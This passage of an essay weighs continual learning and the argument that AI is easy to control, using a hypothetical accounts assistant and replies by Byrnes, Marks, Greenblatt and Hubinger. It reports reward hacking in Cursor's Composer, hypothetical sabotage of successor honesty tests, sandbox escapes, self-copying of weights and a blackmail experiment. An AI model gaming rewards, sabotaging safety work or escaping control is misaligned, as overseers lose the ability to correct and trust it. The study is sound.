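Keeping behaviour fixed isn't always right. If a new law required firms to report double payments within a day, the developer would want every copy to change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats this as a balance between satisfying current preferences and staying close to behaviour that passed earlier tests. A heavier penalty for departing from the old behaviour keeps the earlier test results more applicable but slows the change.

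### Which systems change their weights in use

The general-purpose assistants that most people use do not learn this way. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was still some way off by the standards of the field. In August, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning in current agents as happening entirely through text files that software inserts into their context.

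The closest widely used example of learning after release is Composer, the coding agent of the software company Cursor. Daily Dose of Data Science dates its "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning) to March 2026. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from people using Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Because the updating is central, everyone who receives a version gets the same weights. But at that pace there could be 1,752 versions in a year, and Cursor may replace a model before a six-hour test of it is finished.

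Cursor makes a good case for learning from real users, since a simulated programmer is much harder to build than a simulated computer. Training on real interactions removes the gap between training and use, but it also exposes customers to faults in the rewards. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. An accounts assistant that learned from managers' reactions might just as easily learn that not mentioning Dana avoids complaints.

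Learning after release is also coming to smaller, specialised systems. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature for software that inspects products on factory lines. In November, The Rio Times reported on a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started again from the original weights, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced by self-editing.

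Expectations about learning after release differ. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warned that widely deployed learning agents might arrive soon, while many evaluation and alignment methods assume one unchanging model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a possible end point in which the weights of a company's AI worker are updated every night. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents to the public whose weights can drift without limit, unless such agents turn out to be much more capable or competition from open-source rivals pushes companies to release them.

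### Testing a million different assistants

Suppose a million customers each have an assistant with its own weights. Guo and colleagues needed about 4.8 minutes on two graphics processors to put 200 requests to their small model, or 9.6 processor-minutes per assistant. At that speed, and at an invented price of $2 per processor-hour, one round of testing costs:

| Plan | Tests | Processor-hours | Cost | What a clean result supports |
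|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen model, 10,000 tests | 10,000 | 8 | $16 | Failure rate below 3 in 10,000 for all million copies |
| Every assistant, 200 tests each | 200 million | 160,000 | $320,000 | Below 1.5 in 100 for each |
| Every assistant, 10,000 tests each | 10 billion | 8 million | $16 million | Below 3 in 10,000 for each |
| A random 3,000 assistants, 10,000 tests each | 30 million | 24,000 | $48,000 | At most about 1,000 of the million would fail such a test |

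Once the assistants diverge, the same assurance costs a million times as much, because each of the million must be tested separately. If they learn every night, even the cheap plan of 200 tests each needs about 6,700 processors running round the clock and costs $117 million a year. An assistant that hides 1.5 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 200 tests, so if 10,000 assistants had reached that rate, roughly 490 would still pass. These costs assume short questions to a small model, and testing agents that use software tools costs far more.

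Sampling is practical but, like interviewing a hundred clerks, it leaves open whether the building firm's assistant is among the bad ones. It is also a poor way to find a single dangerous assistant, because if only one in the million has gone wrong, a random sample has to include 950,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The developer could start by testing assistants whose managers often complained about bad news. This would find more faults per test, but the simple bound for random samples would no longer apply.

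Copying still helps with testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries that if evaluators test a learning model continuously, the tests become part of what it learns from. The developer can avoid this by copying the assistant, switching off learning in the copy, testing it and deleting it, so that the customer's assistant doesn't learn from the test.

### Saving, inspecting, re-testing and resetting

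If the developer saves every update, it can repeat old cases again. Suppose the building firm's assistant has learned for 365 nights and now hides errors. If the habit appeared once and stayed, the developer can test the middle version, discard the half of the year that doesn't contain the change, and repeat with the remaining half. Nine rounds are enough to find the night the habit appeared, and the developer can then look at what the assistant learned from that day. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends logging each significant update as an event and checking each time that earlier abilities have not declined too far.

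Storage is the main obstacle to saving a copy of every assistant each night. A million copies of a two-terabyte model take up two million terabytes. Add-ons 1 per cent the size of the model would need 20,000 terabytes. Saving only the material that each assistant learned from takes even less space, but repeating the training from it may produce a different model, as Chang and colleagues found with their reruns. Saving these records has little effect on the assistant's usefulness, but it reduces customers' privacy somewhat, because the developer permanently keeps a record of what their assistants learned.

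Inspecting the difference between the old weights and the new ones could take less work than testing behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, the developer could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests this but says that mature methods for tracking such features through learning do not exist. SafeAnchor's results partly support the idea, because a few directions accounted for most of the safety behaviour. But those directions shifted as the model learned, and when Guo and colleagues stopped recalculating them after each subject, the final score was 5.1 points lower.

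A developer could make inspection easy by allowing only changes that people can read, such as written notes, but the system then couldn't learn anything that notes can't teach. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Steven Byrnes's view that inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require changing the weights, though he doubts that language models could do it even then. Notes may well be enough for less demanding work such as bookkeeping.

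An assistant re-tested on a schedule runs on untested updates between tests, unless the developer holds back each update until it passes, which keeps the assistant's knowledge slightly out of date. Each update also has to be compared with the released version. If the developer only compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a loss of up to 2 points, ten updates that each lose 1 point will all pass, for a total loss of 10 points. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's route through traffic, avoids this by scoring every update against the starting checkpoint. It also counts the cases that got worse, which an average can hide.

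Resetting an assistant to its release weights makes the original tests valid again, at least until it learns something new. With a reset every Sunday, D(t) never covers more than seven nights of learning, but the building firm has to teach its assistant about its suppliers again every Monday. A developer could reset assistants that send payments more often than those that only draft reports.

As a compromise, Liu and colleagues store a model's updates in a separate file, and subtracting that file restores exactly the version that people tested. They claim only that the tested version can be recovered, not that its test results apply to the updated model. The limits on updates also restrict how much a model can learn. One model was taught six subjects in turn, with regular rehearsal of the old ones. It kept at least 94 per cent of what it had first learned about each earlier subject, but its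 initial score on each new subject fell from 0.761 on the first to 0.376 on the last.

Continual learning could also speed up repairs, since a developer who spots a fault can retrain an agent promptly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will keep agents that can change without limit mostly internal and release tested snapshots to everyone else. Customers would again get identical copies, slightly behind the latest version. The company's staff and most trusted partners would work with versions that had changed since the last full test.

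## Does "easier to study" imply "easier to control"?

A developer who keeps the accounts assistant's weights fixed, or saves every change to them, can re-run its mistakes, look inside it, retrain it and replace every copy. No employer can do all this with a clerk. In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose inferred that AI systems will be easier for people to control than other people are. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes's much more pessimistic reply, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

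Controlling a system, in the strict sense, means being able to supervise it and stop it when it goes wrong. *Alignment* means giving it values that match people's. Pope and Belrose expected both to be easy, and thought alignment would still protect people if AI systems came to think too fast for anyone to supervise.

### The argument step by step

Part of their case rests on white-box training. The part about research goes roughly like this:

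1. Researchers can reset an AI system's memories after each experiment, so they can repeat the experiment exactly and the system can't adapt to them.
2. Experiments are cheap, so researchers can try many ways of influencing a system and keep the best.
3. A method that works on one copy works on all of them, which justifies spending heavily to find it.
4. Research on controlling AI systems will therefore advance faster than research on controlling people, and AI systems will become the more controllable of the two.
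5. Each generation of controllable systems can help people control the next, up to very high levels of capability.

Suppose it costs $5 million to find a way to stop the assistant from hiding errors. Spread over a million copies, the cost is $5 each. An employer who spent $5 million to make one clerk honest would lose money, because the clerk could steal only a fraction of that.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Belrose went further, arguing that even if developers could influence AI systems only through prompts, they would be better placed than with people because they could run many controlled experiments. Developers plausibly could learn more this way, since a manager can't test 50 wordings of an instruction on the same clerk. But the best wording they find may still not work well enough.

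The first three steps describe the accounts assistant well as long as its weights stay fixed, its surroundings are easy to copy and it behaves the same in tests as in real work. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* questions whether the steps would describe a far more capable system, which might be a huge number of models working together and using all the computing power that had gone into training them. Running that system would take so much computing power that researchers couldn't easily run copies to experiment on. The group of 1,200 agents behind the Hugging Face attack already came close to this, because of the computing power needed to repeat its run.

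### What people's failures to reform each other show

Pessimists about controlling AI often argue that people have tried for thousands of years to make one another honest, with schools, sermons and prisons, and have not fully succeeded. They conclude that if people can't do this even with their own children, there is little hope of doing it with a machine.

Reforming a clerk is hard partly because nobody can find out what caused a particular lie, try ten remedies from the same starting point, or check what the clerk does when alone. These obstacles are much smaller for the assistant, so the poor record of reforming people is weak evidence that the assistant will be hard to correct. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who disagreed with much of Pope and Belrose's essay, accepted this part. He listed control over training data and rewards, white-box access, and better research into which methods work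 as advantages that developers have with neural networks but not with people.

Pope and Belrose were also encouraged by how well people raise children. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Pope and Belrose inferred that less crude tools should work even better.

Byrnes thinks this gives the tools too much credit. He argues that most people turn out kind mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion, and that saying parents shape children into kind adults is nearly as odd as saying they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* illustrates this with an imaginary alien child born caring about sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach it to speak its foster parents' language without making it stop caring about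 pebbles. Byrnes guesses that the human drives behind kindness would take up only a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

Language models aren't quite like the alien child, because they start by learning from human writing. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an early defence of OpenAI's research plan, counts this as a major piece of luck. Researchers once expected to build advanced AI by training agents from scratch on games, which would have taught them almost nothing about human values. Language models come with detailed knowledge of what people want, and developers have found it surprisingly easy to train them to behave better. Critics reply that a model can know what people want without acting on it. The assistant may know that Dana's manager would want to hear about the double payment and still leave it out.

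### One clerk or a whole office

The optimistic argument compares the assistant with a single person whose mind nobody can read, which leaves out the checks employers use instead of mind reading. Dana's employer may require a second signature on large payments, hire an auditor every year and call the police if money disappears. A dishonest clerk also has to fool colleagues who are about as clever as she is, and she can steal only so much in a day. These checks work even when nobody knows what the clerk is thinking, but they depend on people having roughly equal abilities and not all going wrong at once.

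Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a clerk with a 2 per cent chance of stealing £20,000 in a year. The expected loss is £400,000, and because the clerks act separately, the total will hardly ever exceed £800,000. Now suppose the firms replace their clerks with the assistant, which its developer has tested so well that the chance of a flaw in its weights that leads it to steal is only 0.2 per cent. The expected loss falls to £40,000, but all of it comes from a 1-in-500 chance that every firm loses £20,000 in the same year, a total of £20 million.

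The assistant is ten times safer on average but much more dangerous in the worst case. This is probably a good tradeoff for bookkeeping, because insurance can cover the rare disaster, but a worse one when the shared flaw could do irreparable damage.

The number and speed of AI systems matter, as well as their shared flaws. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI systems with exactly human abilities would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, perhaps 15 per cent if developers carried on as usual, because companies would want to run enormous numbers of them very fast. This is one person's estimate, but running at that scale and speed might make a system harder to keep in check than a clerk, even if it is easier to understand.

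Marks added that equality may be part of what makes people decent. People have to get on with many others of similar ability, so they learn to value cooperation. AI systems will also deal with many others of similar ability, but most of those will be other AI systems. If the comparison holds at all, he wrote, it suggests that AI systems would learn to care about one another.

Optimists can answer that AI systems should need fewer outside checks than employees because they are under much tighter restrictions. Belrose pointed out that developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state. AI systems also own nothing and have no legal right to refuse.

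This is a strong reply while the restrictions hold. But they are mostly software, which has bugs, and AI systems are increasingly good at finding them. The Hugging Face attack began with an escape from a closed test system. An AI system that escaped could also copy its own weights to another computer, and its developer could then no longer stop every copy.

### Whether faster research is enough

Research on controlling people can be slow without falling behind, because people today aren't much cleverer than they were fifty years ago. AI systems keep improving, so a method that controls this year's systems may fail on next year's. In the fourth step of their argument, Pope and Belrose claim that control of AI will improve faster than control of people. Safety depends on whether control of AI improves as fast as AI systems become more capable.

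Greenblatt and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, disagreed about a hopeful version of the argument, in which AI systems do the safety research. Nesov objected that other AI systems would be speeding up work on more powerful AI at the same time, so faster safety research wouldn't obviously help. Greenblatt replied that the safety work could still be finished first if there was less of it to do.

A simple model shows what each of them has right. Suppose that making powerful AI systems safe takes X researcher-years of work, and building one that nobody can control takes Y. AI systems supply L researcher-years of work every year, and a share f of it goes to safety. The safety research finishes after X/(fL) years and the dangerous system arrives after Y/((1 − f)L) years, so safety comes first if

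X/(fL) < Y/((1 − f)L), which simplifies to f > X/(X + Y).

L cancels out, so the share of work that safety needs doesn't depend on how fast AI systems do research, which is Nesov's point. If X is 3,000 and Y is 6,000, safety needs more than a third of the work, whether AI systems work at human speed or a thousand times faster. If half the work goes to safety, the condition becomes X < Y, which is Greenblatt's point.

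Speed does help if someone can delay the dangerous system. With a delay of D years, during which safety research continues at the same rate, the condition is

X/(fL) < Y/((1 − f)L) + D.

Suppose only a tenth of the work goes to safety and L is 10,000. The safety work then takes three years and the dangerous system takes eight months, so the delay has to be at least two years and four months. If L doubles, a 14-month delay is enough. Greenblatt was somewhat optimistic provided developers could get a delay of one to three years at a critical point. He also warned that the job might need the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. That is 150,000 researcher-years, so finishing in three years would take AI systems that did the work of 50,000 such people.

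Nobody knows X or Y, and they may not be independent. Soares worries that understanding networks also makes them easier to improve, which would mean that safety research reduces Y. X may also grow as systems become more capable.

The model counts only useful work, and people have to be able to tell which work is useful. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that checking research is much easier than doing it. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees in an experiment agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. The post acknowledges that this may not hold for work designed to deceive reviewers. An AI system could plant a flaw in training code by manipulating the random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss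 it.

Later results partly support both the hope and the caveat. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made real progress on ten faults that researchers could already measure. *Alignment is not solved*, a later post on the same blog, reports little progress on hard tasks whose results are difficult to score, despite focused work for much of 2025. Deciding whether a powerful system is safe is probably one of these tasks.

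### Each generation checking the next

The fifth step of the argument, in which each generation of AI systems helps to control the next, would address much of the worry about speed. People would never have to supervise a system far more capable than they are, because a slightly weaker system that they trusted would supervise it.

Greenblatt accepted that this works if each generation can make sure the next one has the right values. Even if people could monitor and restrict a new model with bad values well enough to get useful work from it and prevent it from causing a catastrophe, they couldn't trust it to judge its successor. It might behave well only until the task became too hard for people to check.

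The risk of failure accumulates over a series of handovers, even when each one is reliable. If each handover succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If each succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance is about 35 per cent. Marks thought nobody could justify putting the risk below 1 per cent without a concrete plan for these handovers and an argument that it would work.

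How hard each handover is also depends on how far apart the generations are. Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, that most current models are pretty well aligned. In the comments, he argued that progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and its predecessor will keep growing. Another commenter replied that this depends on how the gap is measured. If the length of task that models can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gap grows in hours but stays the same in doublings.

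Neither scale shows whether one model can check the next. A more direct test would plant faults in a model's work and measure what share of them its weaker predecessor finds. If that share fell with each generation, the method would be nearing its limit. Developers can run this experiment now, though only with faults that someone thought of planting. Such checking also becomes much harder once people can no longer follow the work. *Alignment is not solved* compares it to raising a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

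### Learning from failures

A commenter under Hubinger's post argued that alignment is easier than people expected because, as with building bridges, developers can fail many times, survive, and learn from each failure. The commenter doubted that any single new model would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models cost a lot, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

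Deliberate failures help too. Hubinger values model organisms with planted flaws as "a testing ground for iteration", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The events of 2026 partly support the commenter's view, since OpenAI and Anthropic both survived their models' break-ins and wrote new tests as a result.

But learning from failures means having them, and every one has to be survivable. Suppose 99 per cent of serious AI failures are survivable and developers need 20 of them to learn to prevent the rest. The chance that all 20 are survivable is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If 99.9 per cent are survivable, it is about 98 per cent. An industry can therefore learn by trial and error quite safely if few enough of its failures are disasters, and aviation did so because a crash destroys only one aircraft. Nobody has a good estimate of the survivable share for AI, and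 it probably falls as systems gain power.

Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. Hubinger agreed with the commenter that one new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world directly. His main worry is sabotage of safety research. Companies increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones, so a model with bad values could make its successor share them and leave any dramatic action to the successor. For example, the developer might ask the accounts assistant to write the honesty tests for the next version, and the assistant might leave out long files. The new version would pass, and nothing would appear to have gone wrong.

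Developers have a mixed record of noticing when models misbehave. A break-in by one of Anthropic's models in January 2026 came to light only in August, even though it was conspicuous in the company's own transcripts and, as far as the evidence shows, the model wasn't trying to hide it from later searches. Sabotage would be harder to find. One participant in the discussion thought it could still leave traces, because a model facing careful cross-checks would have to reason about how to avoid them, and might do so in its written output. Hubinger doubted that simple sabotage, such as reversing the sign of an experimental result, would need much reasoning.

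Experiments can make such failures less likely, but they can't reproduce the first situation in which a system really could escape correction. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that running experiments doesn't guarantee seeing every problem in advance, since a capable enough system would know it was in a simulation. This is Karnofsky's King Lear problem. Similarly, Marks was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest people, and worried mainly about much smarter ones that behave well in a laboratory and are then released where people can't easily monitor them.

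This worry would remain even if AI systems were a hundred times easier to study than people, because it concerns a situation nobody has studied. It doesn't show that the first such system would misbehave, and evidence from weaker systems still counts for something. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* sensibly argues that a team that can't align weaker systems shouldn't expect to align stronger ones, though success with weaker systems doesn't guarantee this.

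### Who holds the weights

"Easier to control" doesn't specify who has the control. Most of the operations require the model's weights, as Holtzman and colleagues pointed out, and the people who have the weights may not be the people who need protection.

| Who | Re-run a case | Inspect and edit the model | Correct every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own servers |
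| A customer or auditor with only an API | Roughly, if the company hasn't changed the model | No | No |
| Someone who downloaded or stole the weights | Yes | Yes | Only their own copies |
| An AI system that has obtained its own weights | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes | Only copies that it runs |

The last row is still mostly hypothetical, but it follows from the same facts as the first. Anyone who holds a model's file can copy, edit and test it, so a capable enough model that got hold of its own file could do the same to itself. A person who wants to stop craving cigarettes can't copy their brain and test edits until the craving is gone.

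Users have some control over a model even without access to its weights. Pope and Belrose argued that jailbreaks don't show AI systems to be uncontrollable, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling one. Marks found this hard to follow. For example, a developer wanted a model that would never produce racist abuse, and a user got it to do so with a little effort. The user controlled the model but the developer did not, and the user's control does not reassure the people the abuse targets.

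For the public, it may matter most whether anyone else can check what the developer does with its control. METR couldn't query the model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had encrypted it. In this respect, an AI company is like an employer who can read its employees' minds and doesn't have to tell the police what it finds.

The more reliably AI systems obey, the more this matters. A government that wants to suppress dissent needs many officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that always obeyed would remove that obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and *All Watched Over* (2026) asks who would rule it. It warns that power may become concentrated by default, either in the few organisations that can afford the ever larger data centres the most capable systems need, or in the AI itself. But running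 a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has a skill, its owner can spread the benefits by offering that skill cheaply to many people.

Some people who can control an AI will choose not to. Byrnes argued that he would still expect a catastrophic takeover even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution. People already badly want particular results, such as winning a war or making a fortune, and some will conclude that the best way to get them is an AI that pursues them just as hard. Others will remove the restraints because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or to see what happens. It is hard to know whether careful developers' AI systems could protect everyone from those of careless developers, and Byrnes thought reasonable people could disagree about it. His argument is a reason to doubt that easy control would lead to safety, but it doesn't show that control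 is hard.

His other main objection was that the essay described language models, not AI in general. He expects the most powerful systems to learn constantly, as people do, so that even reading a newspaper would change them and cast doubt on earlier experiments. Belrose replied that developers could study this learning by letting copies learn in different settings and watching what happens. That plan is reasonable, although testing many diverging copies would take far more work than testing one.

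### Experiments without consent

Much of the advantage of studying AI systems comes from researchers' freedom to do things to them that they couldn't do to people. They deceive models, implant bad habits in them, switch off parts of their networks and delete copies when they have finished. A psychologist would not be allowed to threaten a clerk with death a thousand times to see when he would turn to blackmail, even with the clerk's consent. Macar and colleagues did something like this to a model in the blackmail scenario.

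The optimistic argument therefore assumes that AI systems have no interests that these experiments could harm. Olah wasn't sure of this, and Pope and Belrose expected it to stop being true. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes a remark from their essay that future AI systems will have emotions and desires that deserve serious ethical consideration. The post expresses the hope that people will build systems with emotions only on purpose, and only after learning how to design new minds.

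If some AI systems had interests that mattered, the features that make them easy to study would also make any harm done to them worse. A researcher who can repeat an experiment 10,000 times at almost no cost could also cause 10,000 times as much suffering. Resetting the model wouldn't undo what had already happened to it, just as a drug that erases a patient's memory of an operation doesn't relieve the pain felt during it.

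Asking the assistant for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer who can train it to report errors can also train it to say it doesn't mind being deleted. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence of what is good for it. A clerk's consent is stronger evidence, partly because the employer can't rewrite the clerk's mind before asking.

Safety and the welfare of AI systems conflict here. Rules like those that protect human subjects would slow the research that the optimists rely on, and might leave people less able to detect a dangerous model. Without any rules, researchers might be doing serious harm to models on a huge scale. The conflict is only partial, because most paired tests on invoices would be harmless even if models had feelings, and the tools for reading activations might also help show whether they do. Researchers could stage distressing scenarios only as often as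 a result requires. They could also keep the weights of models they retire, as Anthropic has promised.

Public opinion may also lead to limits on AI research before anyone knows whether the systems have interests. Byrnes expects that as AI advances, more people will think it wrong to build only systems that have no rights and no aims of their own, and he noted in 2023 that this was already starting. If these people persuade lawmakers or developers, researchers will lose some of their freedom to experiment.
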